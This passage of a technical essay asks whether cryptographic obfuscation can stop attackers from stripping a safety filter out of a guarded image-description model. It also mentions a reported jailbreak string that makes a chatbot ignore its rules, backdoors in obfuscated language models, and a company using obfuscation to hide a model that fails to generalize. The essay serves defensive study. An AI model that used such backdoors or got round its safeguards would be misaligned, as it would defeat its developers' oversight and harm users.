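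The encryption in this version exists only if *one-way functions* exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The theorem doesn't need this assumption for obfuscators that run efficiently, because Barak and colleagues show that such an obfuscator could be used to build a one-way function. One-way functions would then exist, and the circuit argument would rule the obfuscator out.

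Relaxing the requirements doesn't help much. Barak and colleagues extend the impossibility proof to obfuscators that have unlimited running time and to ones that may occasionally change an output. They also construct programs for which black-box access reveals nothing useful about the original source code, but anyone who has any equivalent program can recover all of that code.

### What the theorem means for a guarded model

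The theorem shows that no obfuscator works on every program, but some programs may still be possible to obfuscate. One counterexample is enough to prove the theorem, and Barak and colleagues call theirs "somewhat contrived". SD takes in pictures and returns paragraphs. Unlike the counterexample, it doesn't check whether a submitted program contains a particular secret, so the theorem leaves open whether somebody could hide SD completely.

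But a developer can't rely on a proof that a general-purpose obfuscator gives every model virtual black-box security. Limiting the obfuscator to neural networks doesn't solve this. Barak and colleagues show that, if problems such as factoring large numbers are hard, a version of their counterexample fits into a shallow circuit of threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1, much like a simple artificial neuron, so a neural network can imitate the circuit. A developer would need a proof for a narrower class of networks that includes D but excludes the counterexample.

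The theorem also limits white-box cryptography. Barak and colleagues construct signature schemes that are secure in normal use, but anyone given a program that signs with the secret key can extract the key from it. No method can therefore turn every secure signature scheme into a secure white-box program. This doesn't settle whether a secure white-box program is possible for ECDSA. The failures in the WhibOx contests are separate evidence on that question.

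At the other extreme, users can work out some programs completely by running them. Asghar and colleagues mention a program that reports whether a number x is below a secret limit C. If C is between 1 and a million, a user can start at 500,000, halve the remaining range with each answer, and find C in about 20 tries. By the virtual black-box definition, even the plain code of this program is perfectly obfuscated, since it reveals nothing that a user couldn't learn by running it. Asghar and colleagues prefer to call such a secret impossible to protect. A safety filter that blocks anything with a score above a hidden limit could have this problem if users can see or control the score.

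### Checks for values that nobody can guess

Cryptographers responded to the theorem either by weakening the definition, which led to indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), or by keeping a strong definition but applying it only to narrow classes of programs.

The password check belongs to the simplest such class. A *point function* accepts exactly one input and rejects all others. Di Crescenzo, Bahler and colleagues, in *Practical Implementations of Program Obfuscators for Point Functions*, built several obfuscators for this class and measured them on inexpensive hardware:

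| What the security rests on | Time per check | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Hash function | about 0.0002 s | two short values |
| Diffie-Hellman problem | 0.014 s | under 1 MB |
| Lattice problem | under 2.6 s | under 3.1 GB |
| Lattice problem, with a stronger assumption | under 8 s | at most 68 bytes |

The Diffie-Hellman version uses powers and remainders, as Apple's blinded list did. Suppose the secret is 7. The developer picks a random number, say 4, raises it to the power 7, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder, 8. The program stores 4 and 8. To test a guess of 5, it raises 4 to the power 5 and divides by 23. The remainder is 12, not 8, so the guess is wrong. With numbers of around 2,000 bits, nobody knows an efficient way to recover the secret from the two stored values.

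The slower versions have some advantages over the hash version. The proof that the hash version is a virtual black box assumes that the hash function is perfectly random, and no real hash function is. Cryptographers have constructed artificial schemes that would be secure with a perfectly random function but fail with every real one. The Diffie-Hellman version doesn't need this assumption, though its proof uses a somewhat weaker definition and assumes a random secret. The lattice versions are also meant to resist quantum computers.

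Point functions are one kind of *evasive function*. A class of functions is evasive if, for any input chosen in advance, a randomly selected function from the class almost never accepts it. Another example is pattern matching with wildcards. The pattern 1?0??1 accepts any six-bit string with the right bits in the three fixed positions, so one random string in eight matches. With 100 fixed positions, the chance falls to 1 in 2^100, and a class of such patterns is evasive if the fixed bits are random. Asghar and colleagues also mention a software patch that rejects the rare inputs that trigger a bug. Hiding which inputs the patch rejects would make it harder for attackers to learn about the bug and use it against people who haven't updated.

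Even for evasive functions, it matters which definition a proof uses. An obfuscated password check that revealed only the first bit of the password c would still prevent attackers from finding an accepted input. But it would not be a virtual black box, because black-box access doesn't reveal that bit. Conversely, Asghar and colleagues point out that when a function accepts a very large number of inputs, virtual black-box security doesn't guarantee that those inputs are hard to find.

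### Releasing a message when a computation hits a secret value

A point function compares its input directly with a secret. In 2017, two groups independently showed how to obfuscate programs that first do a calculation on the input and then compare the result with a secret. Wichs and Zirdelis called this obfuscation for compute-and-compare programs. Goyal, Koppula and Waters called their version lockable obfuscation in their paper *Lockable Obfuscation*.

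The developer supplies a program P, a message and a lock value:

```
Locked(x):
    if P(x) = lock value: return message
    else:                 reject
```

P can be any program of limited size with a long enough output. If the lock value is random and the attacker has no information about it, the obfuscated program hides everything about P and the message except their sizes. The simulator in this definition doesn't even get black-box access. It receives only the two sizes and produces a dummy program that no efficient attacker can tell from the real one.

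A wildcard pattern fits this form. P picks out the bits in the fixed positions, and the lock value is what those bits should be. Goyal and colleagues also apply the method to encrypted email, where details such as the sender and subject determine who may read a message. Ordinary schemes can hide the message but leave those details visible. In the new version, the sender encrypts a random lock value under the old scheme, and P tries to decrypt it with the reader's key. If the reader has permission, P outputs the lock value and the message appears. Otherwise the reader learns neither the message nor the details.

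Vault and Tester also fit this form. Vault compares its input with a and releases b. Tester runs a program on a, compares the result with b and releases 1. Lockable obfuscation can therefore hide either program on its own. This doesn't contradict the 2001 theorem, because Vault's message is also Tester's lock value. An attacker who has both programs can still run Tester on Vault, and no longer meets the condition of having no information about the lock value. A proof about one obfuscated program may not apply when an attacker also has a second, related program.

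The security of lockable obfuscation rests on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations that contain small random errors. Here is a tiny example in which the true solution is s = 2 and t = 3:

```
exact equations        with small errors
4s + t = 11            4s + t = 12
3s + t = 9             3s + t = 8

subtract:  s = 2       subtract:  s = 4
```

Subtracting removes t, but it also combines the two errors, so s comes out as 4 instead of 2. In a real problem with hundreds of unknowns, these errors grow until they hide the answer. The calculations also keep only remainders after division by a large number, so a wrong answer doesn't look close to the right one.

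Some forms of LWE became less trustworthy in 2026. Designers often use structured versions, whose equations follow a regular pattern that makes them faster to work with. On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of these. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concludes that the structured problems Ring-LWE and Module-LWE no longer count as hard for quantum computers. The attack is far from practical. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest standard settings.

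Goyal and colleagues use plain, unstructured LWE, which has held up better. Anthropic found no better attack on it, and CIRG thinks some of the company's other results strengthen the case for it. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm for unstructured LWE at certain settings, but the improvement is slight: its running time grows roughly like 2 to the power n/ln ln n instead of 2 to the power n. The proof for lockable obfuscation would still hold against an attack this slow, because it only requires that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the problem. A developer might still need to use larger numbers.

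### Applying these tools to a safety check

These methods all protect values that are hard to guess, but most safety checks don't depend on such values. For example, anyone can take a picture that SD refuses or find one that it accepts.

| What the check looks for | Can an outsider easily trigger it? | What these methods can hide |
|---|---|---|
| A password of 128 random bits | no | the password |
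| One long, random-looking attack string | no | the string |
| A visible score above a secret limit | yes, by halving the range | nothing |
| A person in a picture | yes, with any camera | nothing |

The second row has the most promising use in a guarded model. Suppose a researcher privately reports that a string of 60 random-looking characters makes a chatbot ignore its rules. The developer could add a rule to A that refuses any message containing the string. If A stored the string openly, anyone could read it in the update and use it to attack older copies. A point-function obfuscator could hide the string from people who don't already know it. The check would miss a version with one character changed, although a pattern with wildcards could cover some variations.

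Even this use hides only the criteria and does not prevent removal.

The security proof for lockable obfuscation doesn't apply if a developer tries to prevent removal by making D the hidden message and having P output the lock value for acceptable pictures. The proof requires the lock value to be independent of P, but P would have to contain it. This design also shares the weakness of making a decryption key depend on A's verdict, because one acceptable picture is enough to release all of D.

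This design would work if outsiders couldn't meet the condition. Suppose a developer wants only approved hospitals to use a medical model, and sends each hospital a long random key that unlocks it. An attacker gains nothing by deleting the check, because the model stays hidden until someone supplies a valid key. Ordinary encryption could do much the same, although lockable obfuscation can also hide the rule that decides which keys are valid. With either method, a hospital that has unlocked the model can copy it and pass it on.

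Security against removal can be defined. Asghar and colleagues let the developer name an *asset*, which an attacker must not obtain, and a test for whether the attacker has obtained it. For SD, the asset could be any program that describes the pictures A refuses, and the test could compare the program's descriptions of some photos of people with D's. Their framework also requires a way to generate random programs of the same kind, which is easy for passwords but much less natural for a model that took months to train.

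Meeting such a definition would require a different kind of obfuscator, because a lockable program can release only one fixed message, while SD has to return a different output for each acceptable picture without releasing D.

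## What indistinguishability obfuscation would guarantee for a guarded model

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) can handle programs like SD, which return a different output for each input. Barak and colleagues proposed it in the same 2001 paper that ruled out a general virtual black box, and nobody has found a similar counterexample for iO. But its guarantee is much weaker than a virtual black box's. Whether iO would keep a safety check in place depends on whether there is a program that does the same job as SD without containing D's information about people.

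### The definition

Suppose two programmers write these formulas:

```
(x + y)² - (x - y)²
4xy
```

The formulas (x + y)² − (x − y)² and 4xy always give the same result. With x = 3 and y = 2, the first is 25 − 1 = 24 and the second is 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. An obfuscator could hide which formula a programmer wrote by turning every formula into a standard form, in this case 4xy. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2022) gives a longer example and notes that the standard form of a large formula can be far too long to write down. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) only imitates a standard form. The two obfuscated formulas may look different, but no efficient method can tell which original each one came from.

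Cryptographers usually define iO for circuits. An efficient, randomized procedure iO is an indistinguishability obfuscator if it meets three conditions:

1. iO(C) gives the same output as C on every input.
2. iO(C) is larger than C by at most a polynomial factor.
3. If C1 and C2 have the same size and give the same output on every input, then every efficient test T passes this comparison:

```
p = chance that T outputs 1, given iO(C1)
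q = chance that T outputs 1, given iO(C2)

required:   |p - q| is negligible
```

The difference must become negligible as the developer raises a security setting, which also makes the obfuscated program larger and slower. Even a test that uses complete copies of C1 and C2 can't determine which one was obfuscated.

The third condition requires equal sizes because the length of an obfuscated program usually reveals roughly how long the original was. The developer can easily make the sizes equal by *padding* the smaller circuit with gates that don't affect its output.

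For ordinary programs, running time can also reveal which program was the original. The definition in Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2022), *Spoofing Generalization*, therefore also requires both programs to take the same number of steps on each input. SD as written refuses a picture quickly because it doesn't run D, so it would have to wait before refusing. A circuit can't skip D this way because it evaluates all its gates on every input, including D's gates for a picture that A refuses.

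### Why such a weak promise is useful

iO promises nothing about two programs that behave differently. If only one program of a given size does a certain job, iO doesn't have to hide anything about it. Barak and colleagues show that a very slow procedure already meets the third condition: list all circuits of the same size as C in alphabetical order, and output the first one that computes the same function. This hides which circuit the developer started with, but hands the attacker an ordinary, unscrambled circuit.

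Barak recalls that in 2001 he and his co-authors had no idea whether anyone could achieve iO, or whether it would be useful. According to Goyal and colleagues, iO received little attention until 2013, when one group proposed a way to build it and another showed how to use it.

iO becomes useful when a developer deliberately writes a program that could work in more than one way. Garg, Gentry and colleagues (2013), in *Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption for all circuits*, use a trick with two keys. Suppose a program has to decrypt messages without revealing its key. Each message arrives encrypted twice, under two different keys, with a proof that both encryptions contain the same text. The program checks the proof and then needs only one of the keys:

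```
Version 1:  check the proof, then decrypt the first copy with key 1
Version 2:  check the proof, then decrypt the second copy with key 2
```

The two versions always give the same output, so nobody can tell them apart after obfuscation. If an attack could extract key 1 from the obfuscated Version 1, it would still fail on Version 2, which doesn't contain key 1, so anyone could use the attack to tell the two versions apart. Since that is impossible, the obfuscated Version 1 hides key 1, even though it uses key 1 every time it runs.

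### As good as any other obfuscator

Goldwasser and Rothblum prove a more general guarantee in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (2007). They call an obfuscator best-possible if an attacker can efficiently learn nothing from the obfuscated program that they couldn't also learn from any other program with the same size and behaviour. They show that every efficient indistinguishability obfuscator is best-possible, and vice versa.

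If C1 and C2 are equally large circuits that compute the same function, iO(C1) reveals nothing that C2 doesn't already reveal. To see why, suppose an attacker learns something from iO(C1). Anyone who has C2 can run iO on it and use the attacker's method on the result. The method must work equally well there, because iO(C1) and iO(C2) are indistinguishable.

C2 can be any equivalent program, including the output of a much better obfuscator. Suppose somebody invents an excellent obfuscator called Best in 2040. Best(SD) does the same job as SD, so if the developer pads SD to the size of Best(SD), applying iO to the padded program hides everything that Best(SD) would hide. The developer can get this protection today without knowing how Best works, as long as they add enough padding. Barak and colleagues prove a similar result that states the padding explicitly.

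Garg and colleagues note that iO gives a program virtual black-box security whenever any obfuscator can. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* describes companies releasing obfuscated models that reveal no more than input-output access would. iO would achieve this for every model where it is possible at a comparable size, but nobody knows which models those are.

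The best possible protection may still be poor. Goldwasser and Rothblum give an example using ordered binary decision diagrams, a kind of flowchart that reads each input bit at most once and in a fixed order. A password check can be written as one of these diagrams, but anyone can quickly simplify the diagram to a unique smallest version and read the password from it. If the obfuscated program must also be in this format, even the best possible obfuscator can't hide the password.

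### The argument for a guarded model

Suppose that a program P has three properties:

- *Same behaviour.* P gives the same output as SD for every picture, including "unacceptable scene" whenever A refuses.
- *Similar size.* P is no larger than SD after the developer has padded SD.
- *No forbidden knowledge.* Someone who studies P's code can't find out anything about D's descriptions of refused pictures.

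If such a P exists, iO(SD) hides those descriptions too:

1. Pad SD and P to the same size. They also behave identically, so no efficient test can tell iO(SD) from iO(P).
2. Anyone with P can run iO on it. So iO(P) reveals nothing that P doesn't, and therefore nothing about D's descriptions of refused pictures.
3. Suppose that an attack on iO(SD) recovers D's description of a certain photo of a person. Turn the attack into a test: run it on an obfuscated program and compare the result with D's real description. (The test may use D, because the definition lets it know both original programs.)
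4. The test succeeds on iO(SD). By step 2, it fails on iO(P). It therefore tells them apart, which contradicts step 1.

So the attack can't exist for any kind of removal, whether the attacker skips A, cuts out D, copies the program's memory or asks an AI agent to do it, because each would produce a description that the test could check. If someone with P could guess D's description 2% of the time, an attacker with iO(SD) could do so only negligibly more often, if at all.

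P is used only in the argument, so the developer never has to write it, but P must exist. SD doesn't qualify as P because anyone who reads SD's code finds D.

### A guarded model with eight inputs

Here is a tiny guarded model whose inputs have three bits. D returns a letter, and A refuses two of the eight inputs.

```
input    D    A         SD         P
000      K    accept    K          K
001      F    accept    F          F
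010      T    accept    T          T
011      B    refuse    refused    refused
100      M    accept    M          M
101      R    accept    R          R
110      C    refuse    refused    refused
111      H    accept    H          H
```

SD contains everything in the column for D. P is the last column, a table of outputs with two refusals. You can write this table without knowing the letters B and C. If the letters are random, someone with P has a 1 in 26 chance of guessing the letter for 011. After padding, an attacker with iO(SD) has almost exactly the same chance.

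The letters have to be random for this to work. If D had returned 10, 20, 30 and so on in order, anyone could use the permitted outputs to fill in the gaps in the table. P, like any other program that gives the permitted outputs, would then reveal the refused ones, and no obfuscator could prevent that.

With only eight inputs, the developer could also publish the table itself and forget about obfuscation. But every extra bit doubles its length. A black-and-white picture of 8 by 8 pixels has 64 bits, so its table would need about 18 billion billion rows. Many image models take colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and eight bits per value:

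224 × 224 × 3 × 8 = 1,204,224 bits

The table would have 2^1,204,224 rows, a number with 362,508 digits. It would work as P except for its size, because the developer would have to pad SD to the same length. A useful P has to be closer to the size of SD, perhaps ten times as large if the developer can accept that much padding.

### Switching features off

Ordinary software often has such a P. Garg and colleagues describe developers who want to release a demo or a cheaper version of a program with some features missing. Disabling those features in the interface is easy, but attackers may be able to switch them back on. Cutting them out of the code is safer, but it can take a long time and introduce bugs, and it may not be clear which code the remaining features need.

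With iO, a developer could disable a feature and get the same security as removing it. Suppose a translation program contains French and German dictionaries, but German is disabled in the menu. P is the same program with zeros in place of the German dictionary. The two programs are the same size and behave identically, because the first never uses its German dictionary. Their obfuscated versions are therefore indistinguishable, so a customer who paid only for French can't extract the German dictionary, even though the program contains it.

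SD has the same structure, with A as the disabled menu and D's ability to describe people as the German dictionary. Critch and Russell need essentially the same argument that Garg and colleagues make. But an engineer can find the German dictionary and erase it, while D has no separate part for people. The learned numbers that help D describe a person probably also help it describe a statue.

### Puncturing a key

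A *pseudorandom function* uses a secret key to turn each input into a number that looks random to anyone without the key. Cryptographers can erase particular outputs of such a function by *puncturing* the key, replacing it with a weaker one that works for every input except a chosen few. The outputs for those inputs look random even to someone who has the weaker key. Goyal and colleagues credit Amit Sahai and Brent Waters with the idea of combining puncturing with iO.

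One standard method arranges the outputs in a tree:

```
                      key
               /               \
             0                   1
          /     \             /     \
        00       01         10       11
       /  \     /  \       /  \     /  \
     000  001 010  011   100  101 110  111
```

Each position holds a random-looking number, and the bottom row holds the function's outputs. A public procedure turns any number in the tree into the two numbers below it, so someone with the key at the top can compute the entire tree. Nobody can efficiently work upwards or sideways from a number.

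P refuses 011 and 110, as in the earlier example, by containing only the four numbers at positions 00, 010, 10 and 111. The number at 00 gives the outputs for 000 and 001, the number at 10 gives those for 100 and 101, and the numbers at 010 and 111 are themselves the outputs for those inputs. None of the four gives the output for 011 or 110.

This P stays small as the inputs get longer. Puncturing the key at one input takes one 16-byte number per input bit. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, that is 1,204,224 numbers, or about 19 MB, whereas a table would have more rows than anyone could store.

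The check can be as complicated as the developer likes. Suppose SD uses a pseudorandom function in place of D, and A is still a person detector. Take any photo that A refuses, and let P be the same program with its key punctured at that photo. P behaves exactly like SD, because A refuses the photo before the program uses the key. So iO(SD) hides the function's output for the photo. The same argument works for every other refused photo, with a different P each time. (This version covers photos that the attacker picks before seeing the obfuscated program. Covering the others takes stronger assumptions.)

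This guarded function would be useless for describing pictures, but it shows that iO can make a check provably impossible to remove, even one as messy as a person detector.

Puncturing one photo at a time wouldn't work for D. If someone found a way to erase D's description of a single photo, the resulting P would still contain D's description of the same photo with one pixel changed, which would probably be almost identical. A pseudorandom function gives unrelated outputs for the two photos, so knowing one output doesn't help predict the other. For D, a suitable P would have to lack the ability to describe people altogether.

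### The missing proof for trained networks

No published work appears to show that a suitable P exists for a trained network like D. Without one, the argument above fails at its second step, so iO alone doesn't prove that an attacker can't remove A. This inference from the definitions doesn't give attackers a method, and iO(SD) might still be secure in practice.

There is some reason to doubt that P exists. It would resemble Critch and Russell's D′, a model trained without unacceptable scenes, which might still describe people passably well. P also has to match D's output exactly, mistakes included, for every picture that A accepts, whereas users wouldn't mind if D′ worded some descriptions differently from D.

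On the other hand, P doesn't have to be a neural network or anything a person could design. If some undiscovered obfuscator could turn SD into a virtual black box of reasonable size, its output would qualify as P. The 2001 impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out.

The closest published claim is a theorem in *OML* about models that need their owner's permission for every use. *OML* states that if iO exists for the relevant class of models and nobody can forge permissions, then some construction prevents attackers from extracting a model that works without permission. This doesn't follow directly from the definition of iO, which compares only programs with identical behaviour. A proof also has to identify a program that is safe to hand out and show why the permission-controlled model looks the same as that program.

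Moitra and colleagues use a technique that could help with this. They study a dishonest company that releases a model which is right on its training examples but no better than chance on new ones, and they show that iO could prevent customers from noticing. Part of their proof compares two programs:

```
Open:      answers every valid input
Censored:  the same, but returns nothing if the input
           contains the valid signature for a certain message
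```

Open and Censored behave differently, so the definition of iO doesn't cover them. But if a test could tell their obfuscated versions apart, someone without the signature could use it to recover the signature. They would write a third program that, when an input contains the valid signature, behaves like Open if the signature's first bit is 1 and like Censored if it is 0. They could write this without knowing the signature, since the program reads it from the input. Running the test on the obfuscated third program would reveal the first bit, and they could repeat this for the other bits. So nobody without the signature can tell the obfuscated versions apart unless signatures can be forged.

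A permission in *OML* works much like such a signature. Under strong enough assumptions, repeating the argument for every input might show that the obfuscated model looks the same as a program that refuses everything to someone with no permissions. That program doesn't need to contain a model, so it would be an ideal P. This argument doesn't work for SD, because SD has to describe acceptable pictures for everyone. Its P must describe them too, so it can't leave the model out.

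### Watermarks that nobody can remove

Cryptographers have studied the related problem of watermarking programs. A watermark is a hidden message, such as the name of the customer who bought that copy, meant to be impossible to remove without damaging the program.

Barak and colleagues show that iO defeats any watermark that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. A customer can remove the watermark without having to find it, by running iO on the marked copy. An unmarked copy padded to the same size behaves identically, so the two are indistinguishable after obfuscation. The seller's tool for reading watermarks almost never finds one in an unmarked program, so it almost never finds one in the customer's obfuscated copy either. Otherwise, the tool could be used to tell the two apart.

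The unmarked copy has the same role as P, but here the argument helps the attacker. Running iO on SD wouldn't remove the safety check in this way, because the check affects what the program does. The attacker would get another program that refuses photos of people.

Even without iO, no method can watermark every program if one-way functions exist. Barak and colleagues constructed counterexamples whose original, unmarked source code anyone can recover from a working copy.

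A watermark is more likely to work if it changes the program's behaviour slightly. Barak and colleagues suggest changing the output for one random input and using an obfuscator to hide the change. Cryptographers have since used iO to watermark pseudorandom functions so that nobody can produce an unmarked program that gives the right output on even a small fraction of inputs. That is nearly what SD's developer wants, but like puncturing, it relies on special properties of pseudorandom functions that trained networks don't have. The secret questions in OML 1.0 also change a model's behaviour, so a company couldn't erase them by running iO on its copy.

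## Building indistinguishability obfuscation from well-studied assumptions

Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate construction of iO in 2013, twelve years after Barak and colleagues defined it. Their construction relied on a *multilinear map*, a new tool for doing arithmetic on hidden numbers.

### Arithmetic on hidden numbers

Apple's blinded list hid numbers as exponents. Suppose a user has the remainders of 5^a and 5^b but doesn't know a or b. Multiplying the two remainders gives 5^(a + b), so the user can add the hidden numbers without learning them. But nobody knows an efficient way to compute 5^(a × b) from the two remainders. Some elliptic curves have an operation, called a *pairing*, that multiplies two hidden numbers once. The user can add up the results but can't multiply them again. A multilinear map would allow many multiplications in a row and let the user test whether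 the final result is zero, without revealing anything else.

Such a map could run a hidden program. Here is an invented one that outputs 1 if at least one of its two input bits is 1. The developer publishes these four numbers in hidden form:

```
              bit is 0    bit is 1
first bit        5           0
second bit       7           0
```

The user picks the number in each row that matches the input, multiplies the chosen numbers and tests whether the product is zero. Input 00 gives 5 × 7 = 35, which isn't zero, so the output is 0. The other three inputs give zero, so the output is 1. The test must work only on a product that includes one number from each row, because a user who could test single numbers would see where the zeros are.

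Garg and colleagues replaced single numbers with grids of numbers (matrices), which can represent much more complicated programs. They also added safeguards to stop a user from treating the same input bit as 0 in one step and 1 in another. But they had no proof that the candidate's security followed from a hardness assumption. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Circular Security* (Gay and Pass, 2021) describes two later designs that had such proofs. One relied on a very broad assumption about multilinear maps and the other on a more specific one. Attackers have since broken both assumptions for particular maps.

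### How the maps failed

The proposed maps hid each number under small random errors, much as LWE does. When the hidden result of a calculation is zero, only a small leftover from these errors remains, which is how the zero test detects a zero. LWE is hard partly because its calculations keep only remainders after division by a large number. But the leftover is smaller than that number, so the division doesn't change it, and the user sees its exact value, which depends on the map's secrets. With enough of these values, an attacker can sometimes work out the secrets using ordinary algebra.

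In 2015, Jung Hee Cheon and colleagues recovered every secret of a map built from whole numbers. Its designers repaired it, and two teams broke the repaired version within months. Yupu Hu and Huiwen Jia broke a key-exchange scheme built on a different map that Garg and two colleagues had designed. Their attack needed hidden zeros that a key exchange publishes but an obfuscator normally doesn't. In 2016, Miles, Sahai (a co-inventor of the 2013 candidate) and Zhandry attacked obfuscators themselves. They wrote two programs that behave identically and, for several of the obfuscators proposed since 2013, showed how to tell the obfuscated versions apart, which iO is supposed to prevent.

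Designers responded by reducing the number of multiplications they needed, eventually to the one that a pairing allows. To do this, they relied on very simple *pseudorandom generators*, procedures that stretch a short random string (the seed) into a longer one that looks random. Attacks published between 2017 and 2019 showed that several of these generators were too simple to be secure.

*Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) cites a dozen papers on attacks like these. It adds that the assumptions not yet broken concerned new problems rather than ones cryptographers had studied for years. The attacks did not undermine pairings or the definition of iO.

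The definition did not help anyone who relied on a broken scheme. Some of the schemes had correct proofs that breaking the obfuscator would require solving a certain problem about multilinear maps, but that problem turned out to be easy. If a developer had released SD obfuscated with one of them, the proof would have given users and regulators false confidence.

### From functional encryption to obfuscation

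Later designs started from functional encryption, in which someone holding a key for a function f can compute f(x) from an encryption of x but learns nothing else about x. For example, a hospital could encrypt its patients' records and give a researcher a key that reveals only the patients' ages.

In 2015, two groups found similar ways to turn functional encryption into iO. Suppose the developer wants to obfuscate a program C that takes three input bits. The developer publishes a single encryption, which contains C and an empty space for the input, along with four keys. A user who wants C(011) then does this:

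```
key 1:  (C, no bits)  ->  encryptions of (C, 0)   and (C, 1)
        keep (C, 0)
key 2:  (C, 0)        ->  encryptions of (C, 00)  and (C, 01)
        keep (C, 01)
key 3:  (C, 01)       ->  encryptions of (C, 010) and (C, 011)
        keep (C, 011)
key 4:  (C, 011)      ->  the output C(011)
```

Each of the first three keys extends the input by one bit and encrypts the results again. The user sees only encryptions until the last key gives the output. The user follows only one of the eight possible paths, so the work stays feasible even for a long input.

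For this to work, the time needed to encrypt an item must barely depend on the size of the function that will later run on it. The function for key 1 must encrypt two items for key 2, so it contains two copies of the encryption procedure. If encrypting an item took as long as running key 2's function on it, key 1's function would be at least twice as large as key 2's. The size would double again with every input bit, making the obfuscated program as impractical as a full output table.

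The security proof replaces one program with the other at each possible input in turn, and every replacement gives the attacker a small extra chance of noticing. With n input bits there are 2^n replacements, so each chance must be much smaller than 1 in 2^n. These constructions therefore assume *subexponential security*, which means that attackers fail on a problem of size k even when they can run for 2^(k^c) steps, where c is a constant above 0 and usually below 1. If c is 1/2, a program with 100 input bits needs k to be above 10,000, because the square root of k must exceed the number of input bits. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, k would have to exceed 1.45 trillion. A developer could use a smaller k and hope that no attack exploits the difference, but then the proof would not cover the program.

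### An obfuscator slightly smaller than a table

In 2015, cryptographers could not build functional encryption with all the necessary properties from well-studied assumptions. They had a version that encrypted quickly but revealed only one output bit per encryption, so a function with a million output bits would need a million encryptions.

Buterin's *Obfuscation* explains a solution from 2016 that uses a much weaker obfuscator, called XiO. An XiO can take as long to run as it would take to write out the program's full output table, and the obfuscated program only has to be slightly smaller than that table. For a table with N rows, the obfuscated program's length may grow like N^(1 − ε), where ε can be any constant above 0. If ε is 0.1 and N is a million, N^0.9 is about 251,000. The actual length is this number times a factor that depends on the security setting, so the obfuscated program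 is smaller than the table only when the table is large.

A table like the one for the guarded model with eight inputs already hides everything except the outputs, but an XiO is somewhat shorter. That saving helps with the million encryptions. The developer writes a small program that produces encryption number i when given input i. The program's output table is the list of all million encryptions, so the developer can replace the list with a somewhat shorter XiO of the program. Cryptographers had already shown that even a small saving of this kind is enough to build iO.

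### Computing on an encrypted program

One way to build XiO uses fully homomorphic encryption (FHE). Here is a toy version, far too small to be secure, in which the secret key is 101. To encrypt a bit, the developer adds together the bit, a small random even number and a random multiple of 101:

```
encrypt 1:   1 + 6 + (7 × 101)  =  714
encrypt 1:   1 + 4 + (4 × 101)  =  409

add:         714 + 409  =  1,123      remainder 12, even  ->  0
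multiply:    714 × 409  =  292,026    remainder 35, odd   ->  1
```

Someone with the key decrypts a number by dividing it by 101 and checking whether the remainder is odd. Adding two encrypted bits gives their XOR, and multiplying them gives their AND. XOR, AND and the constant 1 are enough to build any circuit, so somebody without the key can run any program on encrypted data. But one multiplication turned remainders of 7 and 5 into 35, and once the remainders pass 101, decryption starts to fail. FHE schemes prevent this by occasionally running the decryption procedure on encrypted data, which produces a fresh encryption with a smaller error. This requires an encrypted copy of the secret key.

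To build an XiO, the developer encrypts a program with FHE and publishes the result. Anyone can then compute encryptions of the program's outputs but can't read them. The developer also publishes short *hints* that decrypt these outputs and nothing else. Suppose the output table is divided into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 bits, and one 300-bit hint decrypts each block. The hints then take up 300,000 bits, so even with the encrypted program added, the total can be smaller than the million-bit table.

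The hints in known FHE schemes are too long for this, so Gay and Pass convert the results to a second encryption scheme with short hints. Their approach builds on an earlier design that had no proof. The conversion requires encrypting each scheme's key under the other's, like two locked boxes that each contain the other's key.

Ordinary security definitions don't cover such a cycle. Gay and Pass show this with a scheme that is secure unless someone uses it to encrypt its own secret key, in which case it outputs the key unencrypted. They know of no natural scheme with this problem, and FHE schemes that allow unlimited calculations already assume that encrypting their own key is safe.

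The hints may also leak information, because they reveal some of the random numbers used in encryption. Gay and Pass prove from LWE that this leak is harmless when there is no cycle, and conjecture that it remains harmless when there is one. If the conjecture is true and LWE is subexponentially hard, iO exists. They concede that their conjecture is stronger and more complicated than the one behind FHE. In 2021, Hopkins, Jain and Lin found counterexamples to the conjecture as stated. They didn't break the obfuscator, but showed that the conjecture needs more careful wording.

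### Four assumptions that were already in use

Jain and colleagues took a different route, using functional encryption built from pairings. They were the first to prove that iO exists using only assumptions that cryptographers had introduced for other purposes. Their theorem gives iO for every circuit of polynomial size if four assumptions hold with subexponential security:

- *Learning with errors (LWE).* Nobody can efficiently tell linear equations with small random errors from completely random equations.
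- *Learning parity with noise (LPN).* This is also true if most of the equations are exactly right and a few, scattered at random, are nonsense.
- *A local pseudorandom generator.* Some generator produces noticeably more bits than it receives, and its output looks random even though each output bit depends on only a few input bits.
- *Symmetric external Diffie-Hellman (SXDH).* Given two numbers hidden as exponents, nobody can efficiently tell their hidden product from a hidden random number, even on elliptic curves with a suitable pairing.

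The theorem relies on a version of LWE in which the errors are extremely small compared with the modulus, the number that the calculations divide by to get remainders. With 10,000 unknowns, the modulus might be 2^100 times as large as a typical error. Smaller errors make the equations easier to solve, so this is a stronger assumption than many other uses of LWE require.

All known attacks on LPN need a number of steps that grows at least as fast as 2^(ℓ^(1 − δ)), where ℓ is the number of unknowns and δ is between 0 and 1. LPN looks easier than LWE because most of its equations are correct. The share of wrong equations is 1/ℓ^δ, so if ℓ is 10,000 and δ is 1/2, one equation in 100 is wrong. An attacker could choose 10,000 equations and solve them, but the chance that they are all correct is 0.99^10,000, or about 1 in 4 × 10^43.

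The main reason to trust that these problems are hard is their history. Work related to LPN goes back to the 1950s, and cryptographers have used versions of it since 1994. Local generators date from 2000, and LWE and SXDH from 2005. Researchers have used all four for purposes unrelated to obfuscation, so many people had reasons to attack them long before 2020.

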